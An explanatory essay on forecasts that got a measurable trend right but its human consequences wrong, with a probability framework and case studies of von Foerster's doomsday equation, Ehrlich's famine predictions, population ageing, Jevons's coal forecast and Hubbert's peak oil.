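# When forecasters are right about a trend but wrong about its consequences

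## What does it mean to be right about a trend and wrong about its consequences?

Forecasts about society often combine two predictions. The first is about something measurable, such as how many people will be alive in 2000, how much oil the world will pump, or whether a software fault will appear on a certain date. The second is about what this will do to people, such as cause famine, lasting shortage or collapse. Some of the best-known warnings of the twentieth century got the first roughly right and the second wrong. This distinction matters in practice again because many arguments about artificial intelligence also combine a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do with a claim about jobs, misuse or catastrophe.

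A *trend forecast* is a prediction about a measurable quantity or a technical fact. An *impact claim* is a prediction about how the trend will affect people. A *linking assumption* is a claim, often unstated, that must be true for the trend to have that impact.

Suppose a woman hears that ten centimetres of snow will fall overnight, and she tells her daughter that the school bus won't run in the morning. The snow is the trend forecast, which anyone can check with a ruler, and the missing bus is the impact claim. The impact claim also depends on linking assumptions that she never voiced: that the council won't salt the roads before dawn, that the bus has no winter tyres, and that the company would rather cancel than run late. If she wakes to ten centimetres of snow, she has learned that the weather service is good, but very little about whether the council salted the roads.

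Professional forecasters have the same trouble. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions from the European Union's institute for security studies, concludes that people who study the future find it harder to anticipate how humans will respond to new developments than to think up the developments themselves. One of its examples is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which worked but never made the necessary profit.

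### How much a confirmed trend should move anyone

The probability of an impact splits into two routes, one through the trend and one around it:

P(impact) = P(trend) × P(impact | trend) + P(no trend) × P(impact | no trend)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(impact | trend) is the probability of the impact given that the trend has happened. This is a *conditional probability*, and estimating it involves all the assumptions that link the trend to the impact.

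Put numbers on the snow. Say the chance of heavy snow is 0.5, the chance of no bus if it snows is 0.2, and the chance of no bus on a clear morning (a flat battery, a sick driver) is 0.02. Then

P(no bus) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

Now the snow arrives as forecast. The probability of no bus rises from 0.11 to 0.20, which still leaves a four in five chance that the bus comes. If the link were strong, with a 0.9 probability of no bus given snow, the same snow would have raised that probability from 0.46 to 0.90. So two people who agree completely about the weather can disagree widely about the bus, and more evidence about the weather won't settle their disagreement.

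Confirming a trend that everybody expected is weak evidence for its consequences. Because P(impact) is at least P(trend) × P(impact | trend), confirming the trend can multiply the probability of the impact by at most 1/P(trend). If everybody already gave the snow a 90 percent chance, its arrival can make a missing bus at most a ninth more likely.

One exception matters a good deal. Sometimes a single causal model produces both predictions, and then success on the trend is also some evidence for the link. Imagine a forecaster who thinks that an unusually cold mass of air is moving in, cold enough to bring heavy snow and too cold for road salt to work. Give this theory even odds. If it is right, the chance of heavy snow is 0.75 and the chance that snow stops the bus is 0.3; if it is wrong, the figures are 0.25 and 0.1. Before anyone looks out of the window, snow has a probability of 0.5 and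 the link averages 0.2, as before. But the snow, once it falls, is three times as likely under the cold-air theory as without it, so the theory's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and the link goes from 0.20 to 0.25. (Strictly, someone who had thought the whole thing through would have written 0.25 into the formula from the start. People usually judge the link on its own, and they should then revise it.)

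A correct trend forecast makes the forecaster's predictions about consequences more credible, but how much more depends on whether the same mechanism underlies both. If a forecaster extends a line on a chart and then adds a story about the consequences, the story gains almost no support even if the trend continues as predicted.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

When a feared harm does not appear on the expected day, at least four different things may have happened.

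- The trend failed. Rain falls instead of snow, the bus runs, and nobody learns anything about salt lorries. EUISS cites a 1983 article which noted that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, the share of married American women in paid work would match that of married men, 97.1 percent, within fifteen years. The share levelled off at about 60 percent.
- The trend held and the link failed. Snow falls and the bus runs anyway, because it carries winter tyres every year. Paul Ehrlich's forecast in 1968 of mass famine from population growth is the usual example. Often the cause is *adaptation*, meaning changes that people, firms and governments make in response to a trend and that alter its effects.
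- The trend held and deliberate action prevented the harm. The council heard the forecast and sent its lorries out at midnight. A forecast that prompts the action that stops it from coming true is a *self-defeating forecast*. EUISS puts the ozone layer here, thanks to the 1987 ban on chlorofluorocarbons, and also the Y2K bug, the two-digit-year fault in older software, though that placing is open to dispute.
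- The harm is only late. The bus runs at eight and the road closes at noon.

The line between ordinary adaptation and deliberate prevention is blurry, but a workable test is whether the damage would have happened if nobody had set out to stop it.

Someone who sees snow on the ground and a bus at the stop at eight o'clock can't tell whether the link between snow and disruption failed, prevention worked, or the harm is still to come. Each explanation supports a different conclusion. A failed link is a reason to lower P(impact | trend) the next time someone gives a similar warning. Successful prevention is a reason to keep salting the road, although its success can make the danger look exaggerated and lead people to stop (the *preparedness paradox*). A late harm is a reason to keep watching the road for disruption.

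### Von Foerster's equation: a failure of the trend

One failed doomsday forecast of the last century was wrong about the trend itself, unlike the cases where the trend held. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

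They started from the ordinary growth equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and *a* is the growth rate. Biologists commonly let *a* fall as N rises, because crowding sharpens competition for food and space, and the result is an S-shaped curve that levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues let *a* rise. Humans communicate, they reasoned, so they can act together against nature, and a larger population makes a stronger coalition. They set *a* proportional to N raised to the power 1/k, and solving the equation then gives

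N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

*t* is the year and t₀ is doomsday. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) lists the constants found by fitting the curve to 24 historical estimates of world population: K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87. As *t* approaches t₀, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity.

This curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date, whereas exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity. Because k is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time on this curve was about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025.

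The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fine print gave a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years. Time reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. The curve was still serious enough to test, and it was remarkably accurate for three decades. The table compares its output with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at mid-year, and gives the annual growth rate that the equation requires.

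| Year | Equation | Actual | Growth rate the equation needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

Until the 1990s, world population was slightly ahead of the doomsday curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. Population then fell behind the curve, which by 2020 was too high by a factor of more than three.

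Writers date the end of hyperbolic population growth differently, mostly because they are answering different questions. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts it within a few years of 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the first evident divergence to the late 1970s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy faltered around 1993. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year, whereas the equation required it to keep rising for ever. It fell below the required rate in about the middle of the 1970s. But population was ahead of the curve by then, and the curve did not catch up until about 1993. Anyone watching only total population would have thought the forecast was holding for some twenty years after growth became too slow to sustain it.

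The hyperbolic curve fails even when refitted to newer data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and plotted 1/N, the inverse of population, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. A line that reaches zero in 2030 fits well from about 1700 to 2000, but the later data bend away from it. Before 1700 a much slower curve fits better, so no single hyperbola describes the full two thousand years. Yakovenko also recounts an earlier study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried three arbitrary doomsday dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050, on data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits, so a close match to the past did not determine the date, even assuming that growth would stay hyperbolic.

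Yakovenko also proposes his own curve, in which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The UN's current population estimate of around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*) is already above Yakovenko's maximum, though UN figures run slightly higher than the World Bank series he used.

The equation stopped fitting, Cohen told Gibbs, because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." Its growth rate depends only on the number of people, so a change in how many children parents want can show up only as an error. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that year that society would need a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and that holding the population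 steady would also mean cutting the birth rate by about half.

For that reason Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects to treating von Foerster's paper as a failed prophecy. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, reads it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that extrapolation breaks down in systems that regulate themselves, and as a plea to do something about population growth. This reading fits the paper's last section well, but it fits less well with the middle, where the authors confidently state that they can predict doomsday to within about ten years.

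Von Foerster and his colleagues were wrong about the trend itself, because they forecast the number of people and got it wrong. They were right, though, to reject the old fear of starvation. They argued that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves, and predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". After Ehrlich made his forecast eight years later, the population grew much as he had feared, but the famine he predicted did not follow. Grouping the two men as population alarmists who were wrong hides the fact that only Ehrlich's error concerned the link between a trend and its effects.

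### What to ask of an old forecast

Sorting a case into the right group takes four questions.

*What exactly did the forecaster predict?* Von Foerster's claim began with an "if", and in 1962 he and his colleagues published a follow-up on the difference between projections and forecasts. A projection shows what happens if present rates continue, whereas someone making a forecast claims that they will. Some predictions are too vague to count as either. EUISS cites a 2012 EU report that predicted people would feel empowered as part of a global human community, which nobody could verify.

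A warning needs a date, because without one it can never fail. If the harm comes after that date, the forecast was wrong about timing, though perhaps not about substance. Error margins also count. Von Foerster's ran to 2032, but his forecast still fails, because with his other constants unchanged, a doomsday in 2032 would require more than 30 billion people on Earth today.

*How accurate was the trend forecast?* This has to be settled before judging the predicted consequences. The forecast needs checking against the rate of change as well as the total, because the total can still seem to match it for decades after the rate has turned. If the trend forecast was wrong, the case is not evidence for or against the assumptions linking the trend to its consequences.

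The hardest of the four questions is *what would have happened without a response*, because nobody can observe how the same morning would have gone if the council hadn't salted the roads. The best substitute is a neighbouring town that had the same snow but spread no salt. If its buses also ran, the salt probably made little difference. If they stood idle all morning, the warning was sound. Where no such town exists, the answer has to be estimated, and anyone who relies on the estimate should show how they reached it.

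## Why did population forecasts hold while the predicted effects did not?

The fear that population growth must end in famine goes back at least to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the harvest grows by at most a fixed amount in the same period. If both start at 1 and the harvest gains 1 each period, after two centuries the population reaches 256 and the food supply reaches 9. Fewer births, which Malthus called a preventive check, or more deaths, which he called a positive check, must hold the population down long before then. If war and disease don't kill enough people, famine "with one mighty blow levels the population with the food of the world", as Malthus put it in a line quoted in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013).

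Malthus's arithmetic is sound, so his conclusion depends on the growth rates he assumed for population and food. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that he dropped or softened some of his conclusions in the second edition, which hardly anyone noticed. Since 1800 the world's population has grown from under one billion to more than eight billion, and food per person has increased. Even before Malthus wrote, famine may not have been the main limit on population. Our World in Data cites historians who think the main limit was deaths from ordinary malnutrition and disease in normal years.

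### What Ehrlich predicted

Malthus gave no date for the blow. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist whose colleagues knew him for his work on butterflies, did. Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, made these claims:

- Hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began.
- The world death rate would rise substantially, and nothing could prevent it.
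- Large-scale famines would come within about a decade. On the pessimists' view, which he thought the evidence favoured, they would start by the early 1980s at the latest.
- India would not feed itself by 1971, "if ever". He quoted an expert, Raymond Ewell, who did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980.

He also wrote three scenarios, two of which end in nuclear war. Even in the one he called cheerful, perhaps half a billion people starve. Critics sometimes count the scenarios as failed forecasts, which is a bit unfair because he labelled them "just possibilities, not predictions", a label he did not give the claims in the list.

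These fears were reasonable in 1968. According to United Nations figures that Ehrlich cited, bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 had wiped out ten years of progress in developing countries' food production. The average person worldwide had 2 percent less to eat in 1966 than in 1965. The United States sent India nine million tons of wheat that year, a quarter of the American crop. Good weather in 1967 brought only a partial recovery.

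To get from these facts to mass starvation, he had to make three assumptions that do not follow from a population forecast, however accurate. He assumed that harvests in poor countries would keep falling behind population, that rich countries would be unable to fill the gap, and that less food per person would mean mass death. In support of the second, he argued that American surpluses were gone and that Canada, Australia and Argentina would sell to whoever could pay.

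### How good the population forecasts were

The population forecasts were very accurate. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (National Research Council, 2000) found that this was 3.6 percent above the UN's later figure of 6.06 billion. The projection from 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, missed by 7 percent, the largest error among the UN projections. Bulatao reports in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* that eleven world forecasts made since 1957 missed by 2.6 percent on average. The UN's projections were all too high, largely because birth rates in several countries fell faster than demographers expected.

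A later check, Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), looks inconsistent with this one. It found no error above 5 percent in any projection since 1968. Most of the discrepancy probably arises because the UN has since raised its estimate of the world's population in 2000 to almost 6.2 billion. Against that figure, the 1968 projection was about 5 percent too high and the 1958 projection about 2 percent too high. Other UN projections from the 1950s often missed by more than 10 percent.

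Ehrlich's own numbers were also close. He estimated that the world's population was doubling about every 37 years. Growth at that pace from 3.5 billion in 1968 gives 3.5 × 2^(32/37), or about 6.4 billion people in 2000, which is a few percent above the actual population.

World population is unusually easy to forecast. Most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years, so forecasters can already count much of the future population. The National Research Council found that thirty-year projections for single countries were off by 17 percent on average, and a few by more than 50 percent, but projections that were too high offset those that were too low. Errors about births and deaths also partly offset each other. In 41 percent of the country projections that Bulatao examined, forecasters expected both too many births and too many deaths because they had underestimated development.

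The forecasts were most accurate for the world's total population, but famines happen in particular countries, and usually in particular districts, so it is hard to predict famine from the world total.

### What happened to famine

Ehrlich's impact claim is easier to check than most because researchers have estimated famine deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed at least 100,000 people, gives about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. That is roughly 1.3 million deaths a year before 1970 and 170,000 a year after. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed perhaps 36 million people, accounts for a good part of the earlier figure. Without it, the yearly toll before 1970 was still more than five times the later one, even though the world population was much smaller.

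These are rough numbers. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025) warn in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, the notes to the foundation's famine catalogue, that the methods behind the estimates vary a great deal and that researchers barely studied famine mortality in Africa between the 1960s and the 1990s. But even if the true toll since 1970 were ten times the recorded one, it would be 90 million over half a century, still fewer deaths than Ehrlich expected in a single decade.

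A better objection is that famine statistics leave out everyday hunger. Ehrlich cited an estimate that 3.5 million people would starve to death in 1968, most of them children, and few of those deaths would appear in a catalogue of famines. But he predicted that conditions would get much worse, and they improved. Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, puts the world death rate at 12 per thousand people in 1968 and 8 in 2023. A death rate can fall simply because a population is young, but life expectancy, which doesn't depend on a population's age mix, also rose from 57 years to 73. Daily calories per person have gone up by more than a third since the 1960s, and food supply per person rose in every region, according to Our World in Data.

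India is the clearest test because Paul Ehrlich named the country in his predictions. He quoted an analyst, Louis Bean, who thought Indian grain production had reached its maximum at 93 to 95 million tons and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71.

### What broke the link

The assumption about harvests failed first. Plant breeders had produced short, stiff-stemmed varieties of wheat and rice that could take heavy doses of fertiliser without falling over. Under good conditions, these varieties at least doubled yields. Their spread through Asia and Latin America became known as the Green Revolution.

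This work was well under way before Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968, so his forecast did not directly cause its own failure. The Rockefeller Foundation began its crop programme in Mexico in 1943, and the International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960. Ehrlich himself reported that farmers had planted an estimated 16 million acres with the new varieties in the 1967–68 season.

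The Green Revolution, though, was partly a deliberate effort to prevent hunger, made in response to an older version of the same warning. Breeders meant to raise harvests in poor countries, and foundations and governments paid them partly because they feared hunger. Markets also played a part, since farmers adopted the seed because it was profitable. Nobody can say how much hunger there would have been without the new grains, and the case does not show that food supplies will keep up without deliberate effort.

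Ehrlich thought the new varieties had more potential to reduce the coming famines than any other programme. But he listed reasons for doubt: they suited only irrigated land, many farmers could not get credit for fertiliser, a bigger harvest would lower prices and so weaken the incentive to plant, and nobody knew how the crops would stand up to pests over the years. These worries were sensible, and planning on pessimistic estimates, as he recommended, can be prudent. His mistake was to state those estimates as fact, writing that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" when his reasons showed only that the varieties might not work.

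World population in 1980 was close to what the UN had projected in 1968, even though fertility was falling in many countries by the 1970s. There were about as many people to feed as expected, which rules out the popular explanation that birth control prevented the famines predicted for the 1970s.

The assumption about moving food was also weak. Our World in Data describes something close to a natural experiment in northern China, where similar weather caused famines in the 1870s and the 1920s. The first killed between 9 and 13 million people and the second about half a million. China had built much better transport in between, so relief could arrive quickly. Other things had also changed in those fifty years, so transport may not explain the whole difference, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the local harvest determines who survives.

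The economist Amartya Sen attacked the last assumption, that famine means too little food. He argued that people starve when they can't get food, which can happen even when there is plenty. Whether they can get it depends on what they can obtain in exchange for their work or belongings, which Sen called an exchange entitlement. For example, a farm labourer's daily wage might buy three kilos of rice for a family that eats two. If the price doubles and the wage stays the same, it buys only a kilo and a half, and the family goes hungry even though the district holds as much rice as before. The family could sell its goat to make up the difference, but the goat will fetch less if all the neighbours are selling theirs too.

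In Bangladesh in 1974, severe floods led people to expect a shortage. Traders and households bought and held rice, the price soared, and people died in a famine even though, by national figures, the country had no less food per person than usual. Sen thought hoarding and panic buying had also turned a moderate shortfall into a disaster in Bengal in 1943. Most recorded famines did follow a failed harvest, but a failed harvest is usually not enough by itself to cause one.

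The famines that still happen mostly have another cause. De Waal and colleagues find that most famines of the past 150 years were associated with war, and that drought rarely causes a famine unless war or government policy has already created the conditions for one. War destroys crops, drives people from their land and keeps relief out. In the formula from the snow example, war is a way for the impact to happen without the trend.

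They also state flatly that population growth is not a factor in generating famine. Their catalogue alone can't establish this, because it lists only famines and leaves out the fast-growing countries that had none. Better evidence comes from an Our World in Data comparison covering about 25 years. Hunger fell in every country with comparable scores except Iraq, and it fell most where population had grown fastest, largely because those countries had started out hungriest. The comparison lacks scores for Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are among the worst cases and also grew quickly. Population growth therefore does not make famine inevitable, but it is harder to say whether it makes famine more likely in a poor country at war.

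Politics probably also helps explain why India avoided the predicted famine. Sen observed that no functioning multiparty democracy had ever had a famine, since a government that faces voters and a free press has strong reasons to act. Our World in Data found three possible exceptions since 1860. Two count as exceptions only because of how they were classified. The third is the 1972–73 drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra, which fell in the decade for which Ehrlich predicted famine. Scholars disagree about whether it raised the death rate.

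Famine has returned somewhat in recent years. The World Peace Foundation counts as many famine deaths in a recent five-year period as in the whole of 1990 to 2000, and expects the famine in Sudan to add more. These cases don't fit Ehrlich's mechanism of population outgrowing the food supply well, so they are weak evidence that he was merely early. People in Sudan are starving because of a war, and the world grows more food per person than it did in 1968.

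### Ehrlich's defence, and the argument after his death

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong in any important way. He did concede, in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, that the Green Revolution had been more successful than he and his wife expected and had made more food available. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) also admitted that their scenarios had been far off, especially in their timing, but they held that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important in the forty years since and that the book's worst flaw was too much optimism.

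The book's argument that food production can only delay the day of reckoning has some merit. Norman Borlaug, who bred the Mexican wheats, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution had given humanity a breathing space, and he too wanted slower population growth. But the argument gives no date, and a claim about the 1970s doesn't become true because a similar claim about a later decade might.

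In the last chapter of the 1968 book, Ehrlich gives a different sort of defence, modelled on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses little if there is no God. If he was right, he wrote, action would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. This argument works only if the action is harmless, and his proposals were not. He wanted compulsory population control at home if voluntary methods failed. He also praised a plan by William and Paul Paddock as the only realistic policy. They proposed sorting hungry countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and stopping food aid to those beyond saving, a group in which they included India. If the United States had followed this advice, it would have cut off food aid to a country that was about to raise its harvests, and people would have died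 as a result.

Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the quarrel over his predictions resumed at once. The magazine *Reason* called him a false prophet and brought up his lost bet with the economist Julian Simon over metal prices. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a visionary, gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026) replied on 3 December, in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, crediting him with being specific but arguing that a scientific journal should engage with his false predictions and with India's coercive sterilisation campaign of the 1970s, a kind of policy Ehrlich had supported.

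She is right on the scientific point, but her title goes too far, because he was broadly right about how many people there would be.

### Why population growth slowed

Ehrlich's longer-term forecast also relied on a belief about parents that conflicted with demographers' theory of the *demographic transition*. This is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food improve. Birth rates follow, often decades later, as parents find that more of their children survive, that schooling costs money and that they no longer depend on children for farm work or support in old age. In between, the population grows very fast.

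Ehrlich described Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where the death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, after a campaign against malarial mosquitoes. If the birth rate stayed at 38 per thousand throughout, annual growth rose from 16 per thousand (38 − 22) to 28 (38 − 10), or from 1.6 to 2.8 percent. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time. It drops from about 44 years to 25, and growth slows again only when the birth rate falls.

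He knew this theory and explained how it applied to rich countries, where he wrote that people wanted fewer children. He doubted that poor countries would follow in time. Parents there wanted large families, and he argued that family planning, which helps couples have the number of children they want, would not help much if they wanted six. But parents came to want fewer children. According to Reason, more than half of all countries now have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population steady. Lower birth rates also help limit famine deaths, because children under five usually make up between half and two thirds of the dead in a famine, and Our World in Data points out that they are a shrinking share of the world's population.

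A generation earlier, forecasters had got the population trend itself wrong. By the 1930s birth rates in Europe and North America had been falling for decades, and many experts expected the decline to continue. The demographer Enid Charles calculated in 1935 that, if it did, the population of England and Wales would shrink to about a tenth of its size within a century. John Maynard Keynes told an audience in 1937 that a stationary or falling population was among the most certain facts about the future, and worried that it would weaken investment and cause unemployment. During the baby boom that followed, the average number of children per American woman rose from a little over two in the 1930s to about 3.7 in the late 1950s. England and Wales now have more than 60 million people, half as many again as when Charles wrote. Because the trend forecast failed, as von Foerster's later did, Keynes's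 economic prediction was not properly tested in his own time.

### Does an ageing population make a country poorer?

When births fall and people live longer, the average age rises. Forecasters predicted that rich countries would age, but they underestimated how fast. The National Research Council found that 15-year UN projections for Europe and North America underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12 percent and overestimated the number of small children by the same percentage.

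The usual claim about ageing is that it slows economic growth, because there are fewer workers for each retiree and older workers may be less productive or slower to adopt new methods. Two careful studies reached conflicting conclusions about this claim, even though it sounds close to arithmetic.

In *Secular Stagnation?* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested whether countries that aged faster had slower growth in income per person, using data from 169 countries between 1990 and 2015. They measured ageing by the change in the number of people over 50 relative to those aged 20 to 49. Countries that aged faster did not grow more slowly and, if anything, grew faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to adaptation, arguing that firms have more reason to install robots and other automatic machinery where young workers become scarce, and that this can make up for the lost labour.

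In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity* (2023), Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell compared American states between 1980 and 2010. They found that when the share of people aged 60 and over rose by 10 percent, say from 20 to 22 percent of the population, income per person ended up 5.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. About a third of the loss came from slower growth in employment and two thirds from slower growth in output per worker. They estimated that aging slowed growth in the United States as a whole by 0.3 percentage points a year, which adds up to roughly 9 percent lower income over thirty years.

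The state study has the better method for separating cause from effect. Young people leave states with weak economies, which makes those states older, so a simple comparison would make ageing look like the cause of the weakness. Maestas and her colleagues avoided this problem by using only the ageing that was predictable from each state's earlier age structure. Comparisons between countries are more open to this confusion. South Korea, for instance, grew rich and had fewer children as part of the same transformation, so its rapid growth is hardly evidence that ageing does no harm.

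But the state study also measures something narrower, the effect of ageing on one state relative to others. The states share one currency, one federal government and roughly the same technology, and a firm short of workers in Pennsylvania can move to Texas. Younger states gain some of what older states lose, so the loss for the whole country could be smaller than the state figures imply. If ageing pushes the whole country to automate, every state benefits, and a comparison between states will mostly miss that benefit. A comparison between countries picks up such national responses, but it also picks up the effects of many other differences between countries.

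So both results may be roughly right. Ageing can do considerable harm to a local economy when everything around it stays the same, and less to a national economy once firms and governments have had time to respond. A loss of 0.3 percentage points a year is also far from economic collapse. Neither study can show how well the response would offset the harm in a country with a much older population than any in the data, where it would also have to be larger.

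## Why did using up resources not bring lasting shortage?

Lasting shortage seems more likely for minerals than for food, because a field can grow another crop next year, whereas people can burn a barrel of oil only once. If the supply is fixed and use keeps growing, the supply seems certain to run out.

Much of the trouble lies in what forecasters count as the supply. *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980), by the U.S. Bureau of Mines and the U.S. Geological Survey, distinguishes resources from reserves. A *resource* is the mineral in the ground, including deposits that geologists only suspect, as long as someone might one day extract it at a profit. A *reserve* is the much smaller part that would be profitable to extract now. According to the paper, planners must keep redoing their estimates as geological knowledge, technology and economic conditions change.

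Suppose a company could extract copper from a hillside for $9,000 a tonne. While copper sells for $8,000, the copper in the hillside is a resource. If the price rises to $10,000, that copper becomes a reserve, although nobody has found any more of it. A way of processing the ore that brought the cost below $8,000 would have the same effect with no change in price.

*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, which would last 43 years at the current mining rate of about 23 million tonnes a year. But known deposits hold about 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists estimate that undiscovered ones hold another 3.5 billion. Companies have little reason to spend money proving deposits that they won't mine for half a century, so they add to reserves as needed, and the reserve figure doesn't measure how much copper is left. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental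 body, reports in *Long Term Availability of Copper* that the world has had, on average, 38 years of reserves since 1960. Anyone who took such a figure in 1960 as the time left would have expected copper to run out by about 2000.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the first famous forecast of resource decline in *The Coal Question* (1865). British coal output had been growing at about 3.5 percent a year, and he calculated that at this pace the country would use 2.6 billion tons in 1961, about thirty times as much as in 1861. He knew this could not happen, and argued that deeper mines would make coal more expensive and stall Britain's industrial growth within a century. More efficient engines would not help, because people would find more uses for cheaper power and burn more coal in total, an effect economists now call the Jevons paradox. British output did peak, in 1913, at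 just under 300 million tons, and Britain did lose its industrial lead, but a lack of coal did not make it poor. Jevons had considered petroleum and thought the supply too limited to replace coal. Oil and gas later replaced coal in many uses, and when Britain closed its last deep coal mine in 2015, a great deal of coal was still underground.

### Hubbert's curve

The best-known forecast of this kind came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. American oil output had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930, and ten more doublings would have multiplied it a thousandfold, so the growth had to stop. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) worked out in four steps when it would stop.

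1. Output from a fixed supply starts at zero and ends at zero, so it must peak somewhere in between.
2. On a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced. If P is yearly output and Q is the total, then Q = ∫P dt. The total can't exceed the amount that people are able to recover.
3. He estimated this recoverable total for the United States at 150 billion barrels, made up of 130 billion on land and 20 billion offshore. Oil companies had already pumped 52.5 billion.
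4. He drew a smooth hump by hand that continued the existing record and enclosed the right area. Each rectangle on his graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so the whole curve had to fit into six, and output to date had filled just over two.

Hubbert's curve peaked at about 1965. He then redrew it on the assumption that his estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, an amount equal to eight East Texas oil fields. This moved the peak only to about 1970.

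The delay is small because production that follows a roughly symmetrical curve peaks when half the oil is gone. For a total of 150 billion barrels, the halfway point was 75 billion, which left 22.5 billion to pump before the peak, or about nine years' output at the 1955 rate. An extra 50 billion barrels moves the halfway point by only 25 billion, and a growing industry pumps that much in less than a decade.

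American oil output peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. It then fell, with an interruption when Alaskan oil arrived, to a low of 1.8 billion in 2008. By then, many people regarded Hubbert's theory as proved. But output then rose, and by 2018 it was 4.0 billion barrels, above the 1970 peak, as Deming (2023) recounts in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. In September 2026 it was 13.99 million barrels a day, according to Oil Market Daily's *At 13.99 Million Barrels a Day, U.S. Crude Output Edged Up* (2026), which is about 45 percent above the average for 1970.

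Hubbert's higher case got the date of the peak right, while his preferred estimate was five years early. His forecast of the level of output was less accurate. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil points out, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, that the 1970 peak was nearly 20 percent higher than Hubbert had predicted and that output in 2000 was 2.3 times what his curve showed. Some of that excess was oil from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and which he probably left out. Without Alaska, output in 2000 was still nearly double the forecast. Anyone who relied on the curve would have planned for far less oil than the country produced, so the accurate date made the forecast look better than it was.

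The later reversal came from combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Drillers turn the well sideways to follow a layer of rock, then pump in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock and let the oil out. This opened up shales that had been too tight to produce much oil. By the end of 2021 the United States had pumped 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher total.

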